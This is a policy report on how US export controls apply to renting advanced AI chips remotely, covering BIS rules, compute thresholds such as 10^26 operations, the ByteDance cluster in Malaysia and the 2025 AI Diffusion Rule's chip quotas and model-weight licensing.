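# Defining what remote access to controlled AI compute should trigger export licensing

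## How export licensing works and why renting chips fell outside it

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence, mainly to limit China's supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these controls as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). For years the controls on AI chips depended on where a chip went and who received it, so a company that used a chip over a network without receiving it mostly fell outside them. BIS narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026, with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

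ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, needed a US license to buy Nvidia's leading AI chips but not to rent them abroad. In February 2025 it began leasing servers with Nvidia's H100 chips in Malaysia from a firm called Aolani Cloud, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The two companies then planned a much larger deployment of 500 racks holding about 36,000 of the newer B200 chips, which Aolani would own and operate. Tanna and Christy, relaying a Wall Street Journal story for Reuters in March 2026, put the likely cost above $2.5 billion. Aolani had about $100 million of hardware at the time.

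A spokesperson for Nvidia, which sells the chips, defended the deal, telling both outlets that the export rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design". In its November 2026 rule, BIS made its own assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls those assertions contestable.

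The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a report of another case besides ByteDance's, in which INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) through an Indonesian data center to train systems for finance and science.

### What a license is, and what triggers one

An export license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter submits an application describing the goods, the recipient and the intended use, and BIS approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions. A license requirement can come close to a ban without being one. In its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, BIS set a presumption of denial for controlled chips going to Macau or to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargo that includes China. For other destinations that needed a license, BIS presumed approval unless the recipient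 had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying if the shipment meets set conditions.

Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use.

The EAR include a list of controlled goods and technologies, each with a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Under the EAR's foreign direct product rules, US controls can also apply to items made abroad with certain US technology or equipment, so the US government can regulate a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. The controls still apply after the first shipment. Sending the chip from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it to a new user or use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either can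 require a separate license.

Destination is the simplest of the four tests. A chip that needs a license for export to China may not need one for a country that isn't on a restricted list. Before November 2026, for example, shipments of Nvidia's AI chips to Malaysia typically didn't need a license.

The end-user test depends on who receives the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of named organizations that face special license requirements. On November 17, 2023, a much broader BIS test for AI chips took effect. The seller needs a license if the chips are for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. This report calls such a firm a restricted-country company. The license requirement applies wherever such a company is located, as BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*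 (2026), after exporters asked whether the requirement still applied.

End use is what the recipient will do with the item, such as developing missiles. These controls usually depend on "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty.

Under those tests, Aolani's order did not need a license, even though the chips were on the list. Malaysia was not a restricted destination, and Aolani was not a restricted-country company. ByteDance was a restricted-country company, but it was not on the Entity List and was not receiving any chips. If a Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance had ordered the same racks for the same building, the seller would have needed a license.

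### BIS's view of computing as a service

In January 2009, long before customers were renting AI chips by the thousand, BIS told a company in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. It reasoned that the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

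Both opinions are letters answering one company's questions, and the 2009 letter warns that different facts could bring different obligations. Its facts now look dated, since the company described customers storing data or running "pre-determined programs" on computers scattered across a network. Industry relied on the principle despite these limits. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that before the November 2026 rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where the hardware itself would have needed a license.

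The 2009 letter still left one restriction on the service itself. A US provider would need a license if it knew that its computing would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. But the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and the company that wrote to BIS said it could not see which applications its customers ran.

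There is a reasonable case for treating a rental differently from a sale. The chips stay in a building that someone else controls, the owner can cut the customer off, and nobody can quietly move them to a military laboratory. Nvidia also argues that refusing this business hands it to foreign competitors. But when BIS explained the purpose of the controls in 2023, it pointed to what people could do with AI models trained on the chips, including improving the design of weapons. Training a model on rented chips doesn't make it any less capable.

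### Measuring a chip

To say how much rented computing matters, a rule needs a unit. The EAR use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An operation here is a single multiplication or addition, the arithmetic that fills most of an AI chip's time. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. An Nvidia H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

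989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The calculation must use the chip's "dense" speed. Chip makers often advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across kinds of arithmetic. The H100 does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its 8-bit TPP is also 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Under the October 2023 version of entry 3A090, a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the most tightly controlled class, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

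Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in question. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s has about 15.8 million. Aggregate TPP measures speed rather than work done, so it is the same whether the customer keeps the cluster for an afternoon or a year.

### Training and inference

Customers can use that speed for two broad purposes, training and inference. Training is the computation that sets or adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process a huge number of times. For a leading model, training can occupy thousands of tightly connected chips for weeks or months. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for instance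 to answer a question. One answer takes very little computing, but a popular service answers millions of people every day, and the total can match or exceed the computing used for training.

The distinction between training and inference matters for rentals because a provider can't undo training by cutting off access afterward. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file can run the model on other chips, including chips inside China. Inference produces only outputs, and the customer must keep renting to get more.

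It is also hard to tell training from inference from outside, because the same chips do both, often in the same week. ByteDance reportedly wanted the Malaysian cluster for research and development and to serve growing customer demand, which probably means both training and inference. Some training methods also include a lot of inference. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training process then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

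### What the customer controls

"Renting chips" covers several services, and they differ in how much the provider hands over.

| Service | What the customer controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rented bare machines | The operating system and every program on the machine | The building, power, network and hardware |
| Virtual machines | The operating system and programs inside a software-defined share of a machine | The hardware and the software that divides it up |
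| Managed training | The training data and settings, and sometimes the code | The machines and the system that runs the job |
| Hosted model API | The inputs and a few settings | The model, its weights and the chips |

The first two are forms of infrastructure as a service, in which the provider supplies computing power and customers run their own software on it. A customer with bare machines can do almost anything an owner could except remove them. The provider sees electricity use and network traffic, which hint at the work being done, but doesn't normally see the work itself.

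With managed training the provider knows that training is going on, because that is what it sells. Some services let the customer download the resulting weights and others keep them on the provider's machines, which for export control purposes is a large difference inside a single product category. A hosted model API is the most limited of the four. The customer sends text or images to a model that the provider runs, and gets back the outputs. (API stands for application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another.)

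### Five choices in every definition

Policymakers who want to require licenses for only some chip rentals have to decide which users, how much computing power, which uses, and which service layers should trigger the requirement, and whether the license should apply to the access or to the hardware behind it.

A rule could define whose access counts by users' location, their citizenship, or where their employer is headquartered. Users can easily disguise their location on a network, and sometimes they don't need to. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) relays an account of Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models in data centers there. If they worked on site, they were not using the chips remotely. A headquarters test would cover them, and the EAR already use one for hardware. But it would require providers to find out who ultimately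 owns each customer and whether that customer is passing the computing on to someone else.

A limit on the amount of computing could apply to speed, measured as aggregate TPP, or to total work. Both sides know the aggregate TPP when they sign the contract. But a limit on it would treat short and long rentals the same, so a customer could stay under it by renting fewer chips for longer. A hundred H100s running for 300 days do the same number of operations as a thousand running for 30, roughly 10²⁴ if the chips average 40 percent of their top speed. A limit on total operations would treat those two customers alike, though nobody can be sure of the total until the work is well under way. Either limit would encourage customers to split their orders among several providers.

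A test based on how the compute is used comes closest to what worries governments, since the same cluster can train a weapons-design model or recommend videos. It is also the hardest to check, because the provider of a bare machine mostly has to take the customer's word for what runs on it. A "knowledge" standard therefore has little force against such a provider.

Defining the trigger by service layer partly addresses that problem, because the test then depends on what the provider sells instead of what the customer does. But if the rule covers only infrastructure as a service, a customer could switch to managed training and end up with much the same model weights, while a rule that covers every layer would also apply to a shop that pays a few dollars a month for a chatbot.

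The last choice is whether to license access or hardware. If access is licensed, the provider must apply before it gives a particular customer access, regardless of when the chips arrived. If hardware is licensed, the seller must apply before shipping, based on what it knows about the data center's future customers. Licensing hardware fits existing law more easily because a shipment of chips is plainly an export. But customers change after delivery, and a control on shipments does little about chips already in place unless later changes of use also need a license.

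In the 2009 letter, BIS considered a license exception that let exporters ship certain computers abroad on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. The condition therefore limited remote access to the exported computers. BIS decided that it did not apply to cloud services in which a job could run on any of many computers and nobody could tell which user was on which. That difficulty does not arise when a tenant uses 500 identifiable racks.

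## Training as the trigger in the 2024 reporting proposal and the May 2025 guidance

In October 2023, when BIS extended its hardware controls to restricted-country companies, it also asked the public for advice about customers who use infrastructure as a service (rented computing) to develop "large dual-use AI foundation models with potential capabilities of concern". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and a dual-use one has both civilian and military applications. BIS suggested identifying these models by the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights), the amount of computing used in training, or the amount of training data. It asked providers whether they could comply with further rules and how they would recognize a customer developing such a model.

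BIS also asked about chips that could not join a large cluster. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data quickly among themselves but send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte a second across the product's boundary. BIS was willing to consider exempting such products from the controls, which suggests it was more concerned about large-scale training than about access to a few fast chips.

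Industry's main objection was that providers don't know what their customers are doing. SIIA's *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024) said that customers encrypt their content and treat their training methods as trade secrets. The trade association wanted any duty to supply information to fall on the customer. If BIS insisted on restricting providers, SIIA asked for a published list of every restricted entity. Providers can easily screen customers against a list, but a listed company can rent through an affiliate that isn't listed yet.

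CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, opposed new controls on US companies renting computing power to Chinese customers (CSET 2024). It thought BIS had already dealt with the most worrying route, in which a Chinese cloud company buys the chips for its own data centers abroad. It had found little public evidence that Chinese developers were training leading models on other companies' foreign clouds, and it expected China's own limits on sending data abroad to discourage the practice. It also argued that a ban would push customers toward non-US providers and make it harder for the US government to see what Chinese developers were doing. But CSET warned that Chinese demand for foreign clouds could grow if the chips available outside China pulled further ahead of those inside. The later ByteDance and INF Tech rentals are consistent with that warning.

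CSET also pointed out that because the EAR mostly control goods, software and technology, BIS could regulate a compute rental only through its rules on what "U.S. persons" may support. A foreign provider could avoid those rules by keeping Americans off its China sales team. The sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act later set out to remove this limit on BIS's authority.

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) made the most detailed case for a threshold. They argued that renting out chips gives a government more control than selling them, because the provider meters usage and can cut it off at any time. They recommended identity checks for customers who used more than 10²⁶ operations, and barring providers from serving any of those customers who were on the Entity List. They would have delayed country-wide limits until someone identified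 a serious risk, because they expected US laboratories to reach the next generation of models first and be able to give warning.

### The January 2024 reporting proposal

BIS followed up with a proposed reporting rule rather than a license requirement. It published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) on January 29, 2024, under two executive orders about foreign hackers and AI. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's broad AI order of October 30, 2023, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), required the department to make those providers report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

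Under the proposal, a US provider that knew of a covered transaction would have had 15 days to report it to the department, but would not have needed a license or had to wait for an answer. In a message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, the president described the AI order's cloud provisions as record-keeping and reporting requirements. The reporting section gave the department no power to refuse a customer. Another part of the proposal did let the department block accounts, but that power depended on evidence of malicious cyber activity, not on the size of a training run. The reporting duty would have covered a British laboratory's run as well as a Chinese one's.

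BIS also based the proposal on the president's emergency economic powers rather than the EAR, although it borrowed the EAR's definition of "knowledge" almost word for word. A provider that failed to report could face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a willful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

The proposal defined infrastructure as a service as any product that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which the customer can run software that is not predefined. This covers bare and virtual machines, including free trials, and services in which the provider handles some of the configuration. BIS also read it as covering content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. A hosted model API seems to fall outside the definition, because the customer runs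 only the provider's software. The definition alone is less clear about managed training, but BIS's worked examples mostly resolve the question. A US company that agrees to train a model for a foreign company must report, even though the foreign company never operates the machines. A US company that invests in a foreign start-up by giving it cloud credits must also report if it has reason to believe that the start-up will use them for a covered run.

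The reporting duty would have applied only to US providers. They would have had to collect similar reports from foreign companies that resold their services, and to suspend resellers that refused. But BIS excluded US providers' foreign subsidiaries, and the proposal would not have covered a Malaysian company that ran its own servers. This left a large gap for Chinese companies renting compute in Southeast Asia, though BIS had written the proposal with hackers in mind.

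The definition of a covered model had two parts. The model had to meet technical conditions that marked it as large or otherwise of concern, and it had to have capabilities that could aid or automate a cyberattack, such as finding software flaws or deceiving people into giving up passwords. BIS left the technical conditions for later rules, saying that they might include the amount of computing used to pre-train the model. (Pre-training is the first and traditionally the longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.)

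Until the department issued those conditions, Executive Order 14110 set its own. A model counted if its training needed more than 10²⁶ operations in total and ran on a cluster that was housed in a single data center and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second.

### Complaints about breadth, and what became of the proposal

Several commenters thought that the capability test excluded almost nothing. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two CSET researchers, reasoned that "potential capabilities" for cyberattacks would cover any model that can write computer code, which by then meant most new language models. The law firm Morrison Foerster similarly concluded in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model. If so, the operation count would have almost entirely determined which runs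 had to be reported.

There was less agreement about which services the proposal covered. The US-China Business Council, which represents US companies doing business in China, complained in *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security* that the definition arguably included software and platforms delivered online, where the customer uses what the provider has already built. In *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, interpreted the proposal as covering a comparatively narrow set of providers, such as the largest cloud companies and certain data center operators. BIS estimated that between 25 and 1,837 companies would be affected, a range consistent with both readings. The upper figure included every US telecommunications reseller.

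The providers also doubted that they could comply with the proposal. Each report would have included the estimated number of operations in the run, its start and end dates, the type of chip, how the developer protected its model weights, and whether anyone had stolen any in the past four years. Most of that is the customer's information. The US-China Business Council added that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, forbids providers to disclose customer records without legal process. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition asked BIS to let providers rely on what customers certified about their models. That would make the duty workable, but BIS would then depend on the word of the customers it wanted to monitor.

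SIIA (2024) said in April that the proposal would hurt US cloud providers abroad. Feldgoise and Dohmen shared that concern about the AI reports but not about the identity checks, which they wanted BIS to put in place first. They recommended delaying the AI reports until allied governments adopted matching rules, because a foreign developer could otherwise avoid reporting by renting from a non-US company. They also questioned why BIS should monitor training at all, since a hacker can run a model that someone else has trained and released, as criminals had recently done with Meta's Llama 2. They wrote that BIS had explained the danger of anonymous cloud accounts but not why it was more concerned about training a model than about using one.

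The AI half of the proposal lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The older order on customer identity remains in effect, and a March 2026 notice continuing the cyber emergency still lists it (Federal Register, 2026). BIS does not appear to have finalized either half. FR Tracker, a website that pairs proposed rules with final ones, shows no final rule in its entry for the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

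### How to count the operations in a training run

The proposal's central idea, a threshold on the size of a training run, could just as well trigger a license as a report. To estimate the size of a run, multiply four quantities:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Heim and Egan calculated that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization. Sixty days is about 5.18 million seconds, so:

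48,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 5.18 million ≈ 10²⁶

The run would cost about $350 million at the $5 an hour they assume for renting an H100. They cite an estimate of $50 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, which they place well below the threshold. Newer chips would take less time. The 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would pass 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks at the same utilization, if each does somewhat more than twice as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100.

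The 48,000-chip run would not have met the executive order's interim definition. Those chips have a combined top speed of about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations a second, less than half the 10²⁰ the order required of the cluster. Even at the H100's faster 8-bit speed, they fall just short. Reaching 10²⁰ at 16 bits would take about 101,000 H100s, which could finish the run in about 29 days. Because the order required both a training total and a cluster speed, a developer could avoid triggering a report by doing the same training more slowly on half as many chips. A license rule would work better if it used only one of these tests, or required a license when a customer passes either.

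### Can a provider see the count?

SIIA and Heim and Egan seem to disagree about what providers can see mostly because they are talking about different things. SIIA is right that a provider of bare machines doesn't normally see the customer's model. Heim and Egan argue that it doesn't have to, because it already bills by the chip-hour. It also knows about large orders in advance. In 2023, they wrote, getting more than 512 AI chips usually meant negotiating with the provider, and nobody rents tens of thousands of connected chips without a long conversation with a sales team.

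Chip-hours give only an upper limit on the number of operations a customer ran. At 40 percent utilization, 40 million H100-hours comes to about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.1 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit arithmetic, so a customer billed for those hours could be on either side of the threshold. The provider would also have to know whether the hours went into one training run, several smaller ones, or inference. Heim and Egan accept these limits and treat total usage as a first filter, to be followed by questions and other evidence. The filter is enough for customers far above or below the threshold, but the provider needs the customer's help to classify usage near it.

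A training trigger is harder to apply to licensing than to reporting. The 2024 proposal gave providers 15 days to correct a report after learning of an error. Under a license requirement, a provider would have to determine whether it needed a license before granting access, when the only figures it had were the size of the order and the length of the contract. It would therefore need a license for any order large enough to perform 10²⁶ operations during the contract, regardless of how the customer used it. This would be close to a limit on aggregate TPP combined with a time period.

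### What happens when a customer divides the run

A customer can also stay under a threshold by spreading its work among providers. Heim and Egan suggested that providers issue warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the limit. But a developer could do 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations with each of four providers without triggering the first warning. CSET also noted that developers can spread a training run across data centers and may be able to spread it across providers.

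In ordinary pre-training, the chips have to share their updates to the weights constantly, which is much easier over fast links inside one building. Heim and Egan expected developers of leading models to keep wanting large, tightly connected clusters for this reason. This gives some protection against developers splitting a training run among providers. The protection is weaker for training methods that include a lot of inference, which, as Heim and Egan also note, is easier to distribute. A developer could generate the model's attempts at problems with several providers and adjust the weights with one.

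To counter deliberate splitting across providers, they propose a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which would let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. They also want providers to collect the names of customers' owners, to catch developers that rent through shell companies. Providers would give the government regional totals every six months, so that it could see a surge of mid-sized rentals from one country. These are sensible ideas, but they need most of the world's large providers to take part, which a proposal that left out foreign companies couldn't have achieved.

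### Efficiency and the later stages of training

A compute threshold goes out of date even if compute is measured perfectly. CSET noted that developers have strong incentives to reduce the computing that training needs, because they pay for it. Suppose the amount needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, a developer could train an equally capable one in three years with 1.25 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold.

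Over the same period, the biggest developers keep using more computing. Heim and Egan expected the amount used in leading training runs to double every six to 12 months, which would multiply it by between 8 and 64 over three years. Together, the two trends make a fixed threshold less useful, because more and more commercial projects exceed it while models trained below it gain the abilities that originally justified it. The proposal would have let the department revise the threshold, and Heim and Egan wanted it to do so. But raising the threshold to spare ordinary developers also exempts more capable models, and lowering it catches more ordinary work.

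BIS proposed to define training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", which is broad enough to include every stage after pre-training. But the only technical condition it mentioned was the computing used in pre-training. A customer that starts with a model whose weights are already public does no pre-training, yet it might make that model dangerous with a small fraction of the original developer's operations. A rule that counts only the customer's own operations misses this customer, but if the rule adds the original developer's operations, a small company adjusting a large public model for customer service could need a license.

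Feldgoise and Dohmen describe a related difficulty. A developer may train a model in several rounds, and a worrying ability may appear only in the last round or be discovered only after release, so a government that decides at the start of the first round would be judging the model before it exists.

### The defense of the threshold

Defenders of an operation count don't deny most of this. Heim and Egan call the 10²⁶ figure imperfect, and CSET, which opposed licensing, called a computing threshold imperfect but probably the best way to identify large models. Their main argument is that the threshold affects few customers. A hospital analyzing scans or a retailer running a chatbot would never come near 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan count fewer than a dozen organizations worldwide that trained at close to this scale in 2023. They contrast that with banking, where identity checks apply to every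 customer and compliance with financial crime rules cost US and Canadian firms an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022.

Tests based on the type of service or the customer's nationality lack this advantage. A compute threshold also suits a reporting duty particularly well. A government that only wants to know who is training the largest models can accept missing some smaller ones, and an unnecessary report takes a few hours of paperwork. But if the government wants to keep a capability away from a particular country, each run that falls below the threshold is a failure of the control. The 10²⁶ figure came from an order about monitoring frontier AI. It was not chosen as the point at which a model becomes useful to a foreign military, and nobody in this debate offered evidence that it is.

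### The May 2025 policy statement

On May 13, 2025 BIS returned to training, this time under export control law and without any operation count. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) lists three activities that may need a license:

- shipping controlled chips to anyone, including a foreign cloud provider, while knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for restricted-country companies;
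- an in-country transfer of chips that a provider already has, while knowing that the new use is training for those companies;
- support or services from a US person, while knowing that they may assist such training.

This does not require a license for all AI training on behalf of Chinese companies. The sentence that introduces the list limits all three items to cases where someone knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence. Law firms' short summaries differed on this point. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* mentions only training on behalf of Chinese and other restricted parties. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* is closer to the text because it ties the requirement to an intended use such as military intelligence.

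The statement combines access (someone supplies chips, changes their use, or helps), training for a restricted-country company, and knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. The knowledge requirement narrows the statement most. A provider can usually find out where a customer has its headquarters, and it may well learn that the customer plans to train a model. But it will seldom know that a general-purpose model is meant for a military intelligence service, because the model has many other uses and the customer may not have settled on any of them when it signs the contract.

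Remote access therefore does not trigger a license requirement by itself, even when the customer uses it for training. A Chinese company could still rent a cluster of any size in Malaysia to train a shopping assistant or a general chatbot, provided that nobody involved knew of a forbidden use. The statement also did not restrict inference for a Chinese company. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* shows that BIS's announcements that month mentioned both training and inference, but the three activities listed in the statement involve only training. By contrast, a seller would need a license to ship that company the same chips for any purpose.

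Under the 2009 advisory opinion, a US provider already needed a license if it knew that its computing would directly assist certain weapons work. BIS called its statement an update to such opinions and based it on end-use controls already in the EAR. The more significant step was applying those controls to the hardware behind the service. Under the second item, a data center that already has its chips might need a license when it takes on a new customer, because the chips' end use has changed. This addresses the weakness of controls that stop at delivery, but only where the third element is also present.

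BIS also made it harder for companies to claim ignorance by reminding them that they may not "self-blind" and by listing warning signs in companion guidance. As Mayer Brown (2025) summarizes it, companies should check whether a customer's ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country, and should look harder at data centers able to power more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips. Power capacity is a crude proxy for the size of a training run. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, then 10 megawatts supports about 7,000 of them, which would need more than a year to do 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan had cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, only a minority of which ran AI chips. The 10-megawatt figure is a reasonable basis for asking questions, but BIS did not make it a trigger for a license.

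The strongest pressure on foreign providers came from a warning at the end of the statement. BIS said that it might put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models on behalf of restricted-country companies if those models "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses, even if the training broke no rule. This standard is much lower than knowing that a model will be used that way, and nearly any capable model might meet it. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment has good reason to fear being listed, but it can't tell from the warning which customers would put it at risk, and it can't apply for a license that it doesn't need.

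Later deals suggest that many companies took the narrower reading. Ten months after the statement, ByteDance and Aolani were planning their Malaysian cluster, with Nvidia's public support.

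## Chip quotas and model weights in the January 2025 diffusion rule

On the day it issued the May 2025 policy statement, BIS announced that it was dropping a much broader rule from the last week of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply, and BIS never enforced it. The rule would have limited how many controlled chips most of the world could buy and required a license to send the weights of the most capable models abroad, but it would not have required a license for each rental of computing power.

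BIS reasoned that a leading model depends on a large cluster of chips and the file of weights the cluster produces, both of which have a physical location. The government could control those locations while still letting people elsewhere use the models over a network, so the rule put no new restrictions on apps or hosted model APIs.

### The quotas

The rule required a license to send the most tightly controlled class of AI chips anywhere in the world, and then relaxed that requirement for most buyers. Restricted countries and companies still faced a presumption of denial. Companies based in the United States or 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive chips in any of those places without a license if they accepted certain conditions. Buyers in the rest of the world, from Poland to Malaysia, were subject to limits measured in TPP. At 15,832 TPP per chip,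 the limits convert to H100s as follows:

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| Validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| Validated company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

The low-volume exception let a buyer receive a limited number of chips without a license. BIS set the limit, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. At 40 percent utilization, that many H100s would take almost five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit covered purchases from all sellers combined and applied to the buyer's ultimate parent, so a company could not get a second allowance by setting up a subsidiary.

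Larger orders needed a license and counted toward the country allocation. BIS would presume approval until a country reached 790 million TPP and refuse applications after that, although a government that gave security assurances could have its allocation doubled. Because the allocation was measured in TPP, newer chips used it up faster. 790 million TPP would have covered fewer than 25,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

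BIS said the allocation would let these countries develop any model "short of the frontier". But Heim and Egan had calculated that 48,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, so a country that put its whole allocation of 50,000 into one cluster could have trained a model with that much compute. BIS may have thought this unlikely, or expected the frontier to have moved on by then, since it noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of training several-fold each year.

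A country could also receive chips beyond its allocation. A data center company could apply to become a "validated end user", with a separate and much larger allowance in each country where BIS approved it. BIS set these allowances to keep each company's clusters about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. In return, the company had to meet detailed security standards and give BIS a list of its customers every six months. Cloud companies based in the United States or a partner country could get a broader version of this status, which let them place up to 7 percent of their total AI computing power in any one country outside this group and up to 25 percent in all such countries together. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

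### The license for weights

The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list for the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Sending such weights to any foreign country would have required a license, with a presumption of denial if the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the United States and the 18 partners. Companies based inside that group could have used a license exception if they stored the weights securely.

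BIS called the number of training operations a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations partly because weaker models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. It strictly controlled the weights of models above the threshold because weights are easy to copy, and once a thief has them, the owner can't get them back or stop further copies.

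The rule included a worked example of the count. In a simple model, running one piece of data through the model takes two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another four. For a model with N weights trained on D pieces of data:

operations = 6 × N × D

A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion word fragments, would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations and would just meet the threshold. The developer knows the number of weights and word fragments, but a provider of bare machines would have to estimate the operations from chip-hours.

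BIS also dealt with some of the gaps in its 2024 reporting proposal. The count included every stage of training, not just pre-training. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data, and also those spent training the other model if its weights were unpublished. This would have prevented a developer from staying under the threshold simply by using one large private model to generate training data for another.

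Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. A company could also modify an open-weight model without making it subject to the control if the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.) Small companies could therefore adapt public models for uses such as customer service. Larger customers could also do substantial training within the limit, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would keep 10,000 H100s busy for more than ten weeks at 40 percent utilization.

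For the same reason, BIS exempted closed models, those with unpublished weights, if they took less computing to train than it would take to match the best open-weight model. BIS thought nobody would bother to steal weights worse than those available for free. The threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved, keeping the control from spreading to more and more ordinary products. A Chinese developer could also have loosened the US control by publishing a strong enough model.

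### When a cloud provider would have needed a license

A US cloud provider that trained a model above the threshold for a company in Brazil would have needed an export license to send the company the weights, and BIS would have presumed denial. If the customer had instead been the Brazilian company's US subsidiary, the provider could have handed over the weights without a license because they would not have left the country. The subsidiary would then have needed a license to send them to its parent.

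BIS expected customers to use that route and added a warning sign, red flag 28, to its guidance for exporters. A provider helping to train a covered model for a company based outside the United States and the 18 partners should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider should apply for a license or tell the customer to. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) says the red flag concerns US subsidiaries of foreign companies, which is the example BIS discussed. However, the wording covers any customer with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the group.

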